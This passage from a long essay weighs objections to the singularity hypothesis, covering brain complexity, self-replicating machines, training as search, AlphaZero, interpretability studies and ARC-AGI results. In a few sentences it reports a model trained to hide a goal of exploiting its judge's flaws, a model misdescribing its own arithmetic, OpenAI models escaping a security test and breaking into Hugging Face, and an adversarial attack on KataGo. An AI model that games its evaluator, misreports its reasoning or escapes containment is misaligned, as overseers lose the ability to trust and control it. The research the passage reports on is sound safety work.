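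Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves in the same magazine a few days later. He argued that the design of the brain is in the genome. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so he concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, and that people would only need to understand the patterns. Kurzweil had used the same figure a year earlier in a dispute with the biologist P. Z. Myers. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men agreed nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone.

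The small genome is good evidence that growing a brain does not require an enormous plan, but poor evidence that an adult brain is easy to understand, because the genome only works inside a living cell and much of what an adult knows comes from experience. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak estimated in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) that the genetic text for the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far less than a program for an adult mind. A short recipe can apparently produce something that nobody can understand. This counts against Kurzweil's hope of understanding the brain but supports his prediction about machines, since a builder may need only a recipe.

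AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves do not measure how fast brain science or AI is progressing, so they cannot show that either will be too slow to bring a singularity by 2045. AI has since advanced mainly by the third route. Walsh, who uses the complexity brake as one of his arguments, observes that deep learning improved largely through bigger data sets and bigger networks. Neither requires a complete understanding of the brain. Research on learning methods could still face its own complexity brake.

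### Can a mind model itself?

An old remark, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, is that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. One more precise version is that a complete model of someone's brain would have to record the state of every connection in it. Storing that model in memory would take up the person's whole brain and leave no room for thinking about the model.

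The argument is plausible for a fully detailed model held in one head, but some things can contain a complete description of themselves. Programmers have written short programs, called quines, that print their own entire code. A quine uses one piece of text twice, first as instructions and then as material to copy.

Builders also rarely need one person to understand everything they are building. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, yet teams build airliners by dividing the work and keeping the details in drawings and computer files. Cherniak estimated that the human cortex has about 50 trillion synapses. At one binary digit per synapse, which he treats as a minimum, a record of them would take about six terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Useful models also leave out some details deliberately. A surgeon, for example, can know what a heart valve does without tracking its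 molecules.

Dividing the work is harder when the parts are closely connected, and Cherniak thought the parts of a mind would be. He estimated how much an adult knows. If people learn something new every waking minute and keep a tenth of it, they accumulate over two million memories in a lifetime. Adding words, facts, goals and skills brought the total to about three million items. A program with ten million items of 100 lines each would have a billion lines of code, about a hundred times as many as the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of the project's panels, had resigned in 1985 because he thought even that software would never be trustworthy.

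Studies of the time found about one error per 100 statements in finished software. At that rate, the mind's program would contain ten million errors, and their effects could spread because beliefs depend on one another. The program also could not reason perfectly. A computer that checked whether 138 independent beliefs were consistent by trying every combination of true and false could not finish in the time since the Big Bang, even if each trial took only as long as light needs to cross a proton. A real mind therefore has to use shortcuts that are fast but sometimes wrong, and it is hard even to define an acceptable failure rate for them.

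Cherniak thought people might build such a program and then be unable to understand it, and he compared them to coral animals on a reef they have built. He did not claim to have proved that nobody can construct one. His argument therefore doesn't support the premise that builders must verify a program before it can work. Programs with errors still run, and people rely every day on operating systems, which have always contained faults their makers did not know about.

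### Inferring a mechanism from behaviour

Another limit would remain even if scientists had perfect evidence. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagine a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has an error-free list of what a system did in various situations. Dr Conjectura wants a description of the system that is consistent with the whole list. The description can state only what the system computes or also give the steps, but it can be at most K symbols long, because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book.

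For example, the list might record which items a shopper chose from various selections. Dr Conjectura assumes that the shopper gives every item a value and buys only items whose value is above some threshold. The task is to find values and a threshold that fit every recorded choice.

Rich and colleagues prove three things about this kind of problem:

- If there is no limit on the length of explanations, then for some scientific languages no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.
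- If there is a limit, trying every possible description will work, but for some languages no method is fast in every case.
- Once someone proposes an explanation, checking it against the list is fast.

The problem remains intractable even if the explanation has to match only half of the observations, or if the system has few internal states and follows simple rules. Teamwork does not make it tractable either, because an intractable problem stays intractable when any fixed number of procedures run in parallel. Rich and colleagues recommend that cognitive scientists continue with a wide variety of methods, since no single method can be trusted to find the explanation.

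Like the Ingenia Theorem, these results concern the worst cases and leave open how hard the actual human case is. They also assume that Dr Conjectura sees only behaviour, whereas a neuroscientist can record from neurons and an AI company can inspect every number in its model. The difficulty also depends on the limit on the program's length. In an ordinary programming language, finding a program consistent with all the observations is easy, because it can simply repeat the list of them, but finding a short one is hard. A company can accept a program made of billions of numbers, which would be too long for a journal to publish as an explanation. The theorems are therefore a serious obstacle to explaining minds but a much smaller one to building them.

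*Intractability in Cognitive Science*, from Against Professional Philosophy, nevertheless presents the theorems as a major problem for the view that the mind is a mechanism. This is a mistake, because Rich and colleagues assume from the start that the system they study runs an algorithm, and the difficulty of finding an algorithm is no evidence that there isn't one.

### Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

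Living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods some lineages have become much more complex. They are exceptions to the principle that a machine can build only things simpler than itself. The principle seems plausible because a machine must contain both the plan of the product and the means to carry it out. John von Neumann discussed this puzzle in lectures in the late 1940s. If the principle held without exception, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, and Good's feedback loop could not work.

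Von Neumann showed how a machine could do the same. His design has three parts and a tape of instructions:

1. A constructor builds whatever the tape describes.
2. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a complete copy of itself, tape included. If someone adds a description of another device to the tape, the offspring will also have that device and will be more complex than its parent. A random change to the tape can have the same result, although most do harm. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions and as material to copy.

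Von Neumann suspected that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. His design shows that a machine can in principle build a more complex one, but it does not explain where useful additions to the tape would come from.

Algorithmic complexity makes the puzzle more precise. The algorithmic complexity of a text or program x, written C(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

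Suppose that a program p₀ writes a new program p₁, which writes p₂, and so on, with no input from outside. To recreate the nth program, one needs only p₀, the number n and a short instruction to run the chain that many times. So, roughly,

C(pₙ) ≤ C(p₀) + log₂ n + c,

where c is a small overhead. After a billion generations, the program can have gained only about 30 binary digits of complexity beyond that overhead. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, raised this difficulty for self-improving programs in 2008.

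The bound is correct, but it applies only to a program that receives no outside information. AI systems learn from text, pictures, experiments and conversations, and a single page of new text can contain far more than 30 binary digits. Complexity is also a poor measure of ability. A record of coin tosses is extremely complex but can't do anything. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation needs only a few pages of code, but it would never finish on a real computer. The practical problem is to find a program that plays well in a reasonable time, and the bound doesn't prevent a simple program from finding one if it can search for long enough.

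### Evolution and other builders without a plan

Evolution produced human minds without anyone understanding them. Individuals varied at random, and those better suited to their surroundings left more offspring. This refutes the first premise of the general argument if that premise means that a mind must be understood before it can exist. Chalmers went further and argued that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too.

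That second step is weaker. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out an observation selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask how likely evolution was to produce them, so they will always find that it succeeded on their own planet, even if it failed on a trillion others. The existence of people is therefore weak evidence about how easy the task was. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because their abilities evolved largely separately from ours and people could ask the question even if neither animal existed. But they are evidence only about the abilities they have, which do not include designing computers.

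Engineers have far less time than evolution had, but they can choose a goal, learn from existing minds and make non-random changes. Whether those advantages make up for the shorter time depends on the particular methods engineers use, and can't be judged from evolution alone.

In his review of Landgrebe and Smith, Saba recalls a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that people can build systems they cannot understand. Saba's example is a program that changes its own behaviour as it runs. A much simpler program also illustrates the point. It starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. It repeats this with each result and stops if it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb to 9,232 before reaching 1 after 111 steps. A beginner can write this program in a few lines, but more than 80 years after Lothar Collatz posed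 the problem in 1937, mathematicians still could not prove that it stops for every starting number.

Turing expected people to build AI without fully understanding how it works. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) defined the kind of machine he had in mind to include one whose engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how it works because their method was largely experimental. Later in the paper, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and predicted that its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it.

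### Training as a search

Modern AI companies work much as Turing suggested. They choose the overall structure of a network, and training finds the weights. A typical training run repeats four steps:

1. The network receives an example and produces an output.
2. A formula measures how far the output is from the desired one.
3. An algorithm calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller.
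4. The algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with a single weight, w, shows how this works. It multiplies its input by w, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 instead of 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope at w = 1 is −16, so increasing w will reduce the error. If the algorithm moves w by one twentieth of the slope each time, w becomes 1.8, then 2.28, then about 2.57, and approaches 3, a value the engineer did not enter anywhere.

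Anyone can see what this finished network does, because it only multiplies by 3. A large language model has billions of weights, and most of them mean nothing on their own. Its makers understand the training procedure, which they designed, far better than the network it produces. In this sense, training is a search through possible programs. Unlike evolution, it does not rely on random changes, because the third step determines which way to move each weight.

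In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same method, starting with only the rules. For any position, its network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The network's weights were random at first, so both outputs were useless. AlphaZero then played against itself. Before each move it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to choose which moves to explore. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone.

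The games became the training data. For each position, the algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small term that discouraged large weights. Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each move a, pₐ is the network's probability and πₐ is the probability that the search arrived at. The network thus learned to predict both the outcome of the game and the conclusions of its own search. A better network made the next search better, which produced better training data.

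AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing about 44 million games against itself. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. DeepMind's researchers could not have written down the knowledge that guided its choices.

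AlphaZero is also a counterexample to the idea that more ability requires more complexity. Its code, the rules of chess and a record of the random choices made in training would be enough to recreate the trained network. Apart from that randomness, the trained network therefore has little more algorithmic complexity than the short program that produced it. Computation during training made it play far better than the untrained network.

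Chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules provide a perfect simulator and every game has a definite result. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital. Companies train language models first on text written by people, then on problems with checkable answers and on human judgements of the models' replies. How far this training can go depends on data and feedback. AlphaZero shows only that people can build a system with superhuman skill without first understanding the skill.

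### How much can researchers explain?

People can also study a network after building it. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero that corresponded to chess ideas missing from human games. They chose positions that illustrated these ideas and gave them to four leading grandmasters as puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind. People could therefore learn some chess ideas from AlphaZero that its makers had not programmed into it.

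Language models are harder to study. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published an analysis of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model's calculations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea. They traced which features influenced others while the model answered a question. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

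They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore not always reliable.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful explanation covered only part of the calculation, and working it out took a person hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more pessimistic that month. It reported that similar features were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and it made this line of research a lower priority.

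A partial understanding can still be useful. In another Anthropic experiment of March 2025, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automated judge of its answers, even by exploiting the judge's flaws. Four other teams then tried to discover the goal. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

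In November 2025, OpenAI researchers built small models that were easier to read from the start. They forced nearly all the weights to zero, so that each part had few connections. In one such model, they traced the complete mechanism for choosing whether to end a piece of text in a computer program with a single or double quotation mark. They estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability. Developers may therefore have to give up much capability to get a model they can fully explain.

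### What opacity still prevents

When a machine's workings are opaque, it is hard to know what it has replicated. Claude adds numbers by a different method from the one taught in schools, and its correct answers alone would not have revealed this. Cherniak remarked that even if Martians gave people the correct program for the human mind, people might be unable to verify it. This is a serious problem for psychologists who use AI models to explain human thought, and for anyone who hopes to upload their mind. It matters much less to the singularity hypothesis, which requires machines to have certain abilities, whether or not they work like human minds.

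It also makes failures hard to predict. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, had played better than any human for years when researchers trained another program to look for its weaknesses. The attacking program was poor at ordinary Go, but its games showed that KataGo often misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, exploited this weakness to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. KataGo's developers trained it to resist the attack, but new attacking programs could still beat it.

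Years of games had not exposed the weakness, because ordinary opponents rarely create such positions. Cherniak had foreseen this kind of difficulty. Testing a sample of cases gives confidence only if the tester knows which cases will matter. For a general intelligence, those cases depend on everything people might want from it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a far more serious failure than losing a game of Go.

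Finally, opacity makes it hard to improve a system by design. When developers can't tell why a model fails, they often have to change the data or the training method, train a new model and see whether it does better. Walsh noted in 2016 that better speech recognition had not made deep learning itself any better, and that people had worked hard for every improvement to the algorithms.

A machine that builds its own successor might face the same problem, since being intelligent does not guarantee that it can understand its own weights. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) compares such a machine to people, who have access to their own source code in the form of DNA but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above the human level a machine would have to be to overcome this "complexity barrier".

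But a machine would have options that people lack. Yampolskiy points out that software is easy to copy and much quicker to modify than DNA. An AI system could train many altered versions of itself, test them all and keep the best one without knowing why it was better. Each trial would take time and computing power, so this lack of understanding could slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it.

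## Is there a single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass us?

A machine that trains many altered versions of itself and keeps the best one can compare their scores if it only needs to improve at a single task. The singularity hypothesis makes a broader claim, that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and some sceptics, including Riemer and Peter, think this claim has no clear meaning. They regard intelligence as a set of abilities fitted to particular problems, so a machine could overtake people at one task after another without ever passing them on a general scale.

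### Pinker's gadget

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of this objection. He has long championed the computational theory of mind, which says that thinking is a kind of computation, so he does not share Penrose's doubts about thinking machines. In a conversation with David Deutsch, published by Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he called intelligence "a gadget", meaning an algorithm, or a set of them, that solves certain problems in certain environments and may fail elsewhere.

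In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania asked Pinker whether arguments about IQ had taught people to place all species and machines on a single scale. Pinker thinks that IQ tests have misled people about this. Einstein presumably had more of whatever the tests measure than the average person, so people are tempted to imagine purifying this substance and putting more of it into a computer.

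The objection is consistent with IQ tests working for people. Similarly, children who run fast tend to jump far, so one number can summarise much of the difference in athletic ability between two children, but it would be useless for comparing a cheetah with a dolphin.

Pinker adds that an intelligent system can learn some things about the world only by observation and experiment. No amount of thought will reveal whether a new drug is safe if nobody has the relevant data. This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, and Yampolskiy does list "omniscience", by which he means complete knowledge across disciplines, among the possible advantages of AI. But people learn under the same limit, and some of them learn far more than others from the same experiment, so a machine could surpass people without being omniscient.

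### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a related case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire most human abilities. Much of what makes people capable also lies in books, tools and other people. Chollet concluded that a better brain alone would not produce runaway growth.

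He also appealed to the theorem that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. This objection has the same weakness as the Ingenia Theorem, because most of those problems have no pattern and nobody will face them.

His argument about surroundings is stronger, but surroundings are not enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. She learned many household habits but never learned to speak. The brain therefore also limits what an individual can learn, and a machine with a better one might learn more from the same culture. Language models already learn from a large part of the written record, and companies can run thousands of copies that work together.

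In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed a definition. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over some range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. For a single task, the idea is roughly

intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The full formula measures these quantities with algorithmic complexity and averages the result over the chosen tasks. Suppose two learners each start with knowledge worth 10 units and reach the same level of skill at an equally unfamiliar game. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990. Their totals are 20 and 1,000, so the first learner counts as 50 times as intelligent.

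By this definition, AlphaZero's victories at chess are poor evidence of intelligence, because it needed about 44 million practice games. Chollet is right that such skill may not carry over to other tasks, but a skill can change the world however inefficiently a system acquired it. If a machine became a better AI researcher than a person because a company paid for it to practise a million times as much, its designs would be as good as if it had learned quickly. Efficiency matters more in new areas of research, where there may be few examples to learn from.

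Chollet's definition puts systems on a scale only after someone has chosen the tasks. He chose tasks that people can do, and he thought it misguided to claim to measure intelligence across all possible tasks.

### The fast-thinking dog

Some supporters of the singularity hypothesis base their argument on the fact that electronic circuits work much faster than neurons. Walsh replies that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, and he quotes Pinker's 2008 remark that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

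Yampolskiy has several answers to Walsh's argument. IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and a dog with thousands of years of lessons might learn to play decent chess. Speed has already given computers new abilities, since an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s was too slow to recognise live speech and a faster one can do it. He says Walsh's argument is speculation until someone speeds up an accurate simulation of a dog.

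The same is true of Yampolskiy's dog. The point about IQ tests is also weak, because extra speed helps only with questions the thinker could eventually answer. Still, the argument about the dog matters less once a machine has the relevant ability. A program that can do a year of useful research in a week has a large advantage over a human researcher, even if a human could eventually come up with all the same ideas.

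Walsh also argues that human-level intelligence is not a special threshold for machines. Human abilities vary, and they lie on a wide spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. He therefore asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived before runaway growth began. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and Walsh expects us to learn the same from AI. He allows that there may be a tipping point at some other level of intelligence.

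Yampolskiy replies that the human level is special because of the Church–Turing thesis. In the form he uses, it says that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. That would make a person equivalent to a universal machine, one that can run any program. But a laptop with unlimited storage is also equivalent to such a machine, and laptops did not start an intelligence explosion. The thesis concerns what a system could eventually compute, so it doesn't distinguish Einstein from a patient clerk. Walsh therefore has the stronger argument here. A better reason to care about the human level is that people do AI research now, so a machine that matched the researchers could join in or replace them.

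### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on the dangers of AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and published his case as *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Among other things, it argues that stories of doom confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which is a separate question. Alexander soon replied with his own letter, which addresses Pinker's argument about scale first.

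Pinker objects that stories of machines surpassing us treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this just before the human level.

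This reply works well for comparisons between models. Extending it to comparisons between models and people needs more support, because having no reason to expect progress to stop at a particular point does not prove that it will pass that point. Still, anyone who is confident that progress will stop there has the burden of proof.

Alexander then turns to Pinker's record. In 2022 the two joined a debate about whether larger language models would keep improving. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had found that early models could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and GPT-4 could do the sum.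 In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, as IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports. His wrong forecast does not refute his view of what intelligence is. But Alexander correctly predicted improvements across many tasks by treating intelligence as something that grows with a model's size and training data, so that idea must have some content.

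Alexander responds to the claim that a mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others by arguing that abilities tend to rise together. He cites studies of rats, primates and birds, and of AI models. The evidence from animals is weaker than he suggests. He says a study by Evan MacLean and colleagues extended the result to birds, but it compared 36 species on only two tests of self-control. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees and children aged two and a half did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes, but that the children were far better at learning from others, an important difference that a single score would hide.

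Alexander accepts that AI is "spiky", meaning much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He expects this phase to end, because a system that keeps improving should eventually beat people even at its weakest tasks. His conclusion follows only if AI keeps improving at those tasks too. Robots have improved much more slowly at housework than language models have at mathematics.

Alexander also brings up *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a person because size has no clear meaning. A snake is long but thin, and a bubble has a large surface with little in it. But a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks a machine could be just as obviously more intelligent than one.

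Pinker answered in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens by attacking *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism instead of an elixir. Her question, "Smarter at what?", is a fair one to ask about a machine "significantly smarter than humans".

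### When can two systems be ranked?

Suppose that three systems take two tests, each marked out of 100.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Planning a wedding | 40 | 80 | 85 |

System C is better than A and B at both tasks, so it ranks first whatever weight each task gets. The order of A and B depends on the weights. If theorems count for a share w of the total, A scores 90w + 40(1 − w) and B scores 60w + 80(1 − w), so A ranks above B only if w is more than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Two people who weight the tasks differently could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent.

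Changing how the tests are marked can also reverse the order of A and B, but it cannot move either above C as long as a better performance always receives a higher mark.

The cruise ship resembles system C because it is bigger than a person in every ordinary dimension. GPT-6 also resembles system C when Alexander compares it with GPT-2. Today's AI and a human being are more like A and B. Pinker's objection therefore applies to claims that AI has already passed people in general, but it doesn't make the idea of a superintelligence meaningless. A machine that was better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task would outrank them under any sensible weighting.

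The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion needs more than a ranking, however, because it is about the speed of growth. Walsh points out that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. If four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, their intelligence grows exponentially, but on a logarithmic scale the same scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Both scales rank the machines in the same order. Anyone who says that intelligence will accelerate therefore has to say what the units are and why they are the right ones.

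### Do benchmark scores rise together?

Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis identifies a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that account for such correlations. If one factor accounts for most of the differences in people's scores, a single number is a good summary of each person's results.

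Alexander cites *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), a study of language models by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in which one factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores and two more explained most of the rest. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, relies on the same pattern.

Later analyses found a similar mixture. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found one main dimension of general capability and a smaller second one. Models high on the second dimension, typically Anthropic's Claude models, were good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images. In *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025), Aviya Maimon and colleagues analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with a small set of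 separate skills.

A figure like 80 per cent depends heavily on which models the researchers include. Suppose that, across a mix of very weak and very strong models, general ability contributes 80 units of variance and everything else contributes 20, so general ability explains 80 per cent of the total. The leading models of a single year may differ much less in general ability. If it contributes only 10 units among them while everything else still contributes 20, it explains only a third. A single score can therefore be excellent for telling GPT-2 from GPT-6 but of little help in choosing between two current rivals.

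Alexander thinks scores rise together because larger models trained on more data become better at everything. Ryan Kearns warns in *Quantifying Construct Validity in Large Language Model Evaluations* (2026) that the factors researchers extract from benchmarks are often just proxies for model size. If so, the general factor partly reflects how companies build these models, with ever more computing power and text on every subject. AlphaZero had plenty of computing power but trained only on board games, so it learned nothing about other subjects.

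These studies also compare language models with one another. They show that a single scale fits the models fairly well, better than Pinker's objection would suggest, but they don't show that people fall on the same scale. A person who can't match a language model at translating 50 languages may still be much better at running a kitchen.

### Three rounds of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, called ARC and later renamed ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule for the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, to fill every closed outline with yellow. Solving them takes little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

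| Test | What is new | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Rules that the solver infers from a few examples | About 20% (best program in a 2020 contest) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules that interact | Under 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

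Progress on the first test was slow for years. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5 per cent of the puzzles. That December an early version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent. Models were solving most of the second test less than a year after its release.

In ARC-AGI-3, the player must discover both the rules and the goal of each game by trying things out. People can solve all of the games. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need and squares the ratio, so a system that solves a level with ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 per cent. The first scores, below 1 per cent, therefore made the models seem even less capable than they were. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent.

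GPT-6 Astra has two scores because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, used two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The score was 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web instead credited the harness in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

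The standard harness is the fair way to compare Astra with other models. The higher score shows what Astra can do with better tools, much as a mathematician does better with paper. If the tools work equally well on unfamiliar tasks, there is no reason to discount the higher score. If OpenAI had tuned the tools to this particular kind of game, that would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition and lower the model's rating. Even with the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months.

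The three rounds are evidence against treating an early failure as proof that machines will always lack some ability. They also support part of the sceptics' case. In March 2026, models that could write professional software scored almost nothing on games that untrained people can work out, so skill at one task was a bad guide to skill at another. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

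### Does an intelligence explosion need a single scale?

Good's feedback loop requires only skill at designing machines, so Chalmers could offer a version of his argument in 2010 that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability, G, such that a system with more of G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires that another ability we care about, H, rises along with G. If both conditions hold, an explosion in G brings an explosion in H.

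AI research is the obvious candidate for G. The factor analyses make the second condition plausible for tasks that resemble today's benchmarks, because abilities on those tasks have mostly risen together. H might lag far behind G for physical work or for anything else that requires slow experience of the world. An intelligence explosion could then transform software and mathematics long before machines could do plumbing well.

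Walsh would still object that skill at a task is different from the ability to improve that skill. People find it much easier to get better at chess than to get better at learning in general. Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but answers that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every field, including AI research. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether such a machine will exist. It also doesn't cover a machine that is superhuman at most things and mediocre at inventing learning algorithms.

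Researchers can test skill at AI research directly by measuring how long a team of machines takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard, and whether the next generation does it faster. The choice of standard still matters, because a company that optimises for coding tests may get models that improve at little besides coding. But months and computing power are not arbitrary units like points on an intelligence scale, so the result would not depend on whether the scale was linear or logarithmic.

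## Do long-run trends point to a singularity?

Ray Kurzweil bases his argument for the singularity on the whole history of life and technology. He thinks it shows change speeding up, steadily enough to extrapolate. If he is right, the trend should continue whichever machines carry it on, so his argument does not depend on what intelligence is or on how fast AI research is going.

### The law of accelerating returns

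Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress speeds up because each stage of evolution or technology provides the tools for the next. He adds that success attracts more money, which speeds progress up further, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it and growth continues.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His figure applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years, which hardly changes the argument. Kurzweil himself says that this growth never becomes infinite. By "singularity" he means change so fast that it looks like a rupture to people with ordinary brains.

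Ray Kurzweil's best evidence for a singularity comes from computing. He found that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend held across five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected it to outlast Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It has continued, but more slowly. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006, so growth was still exponential but the doubling time was no longer shrinking.

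### How the chart of milestones works

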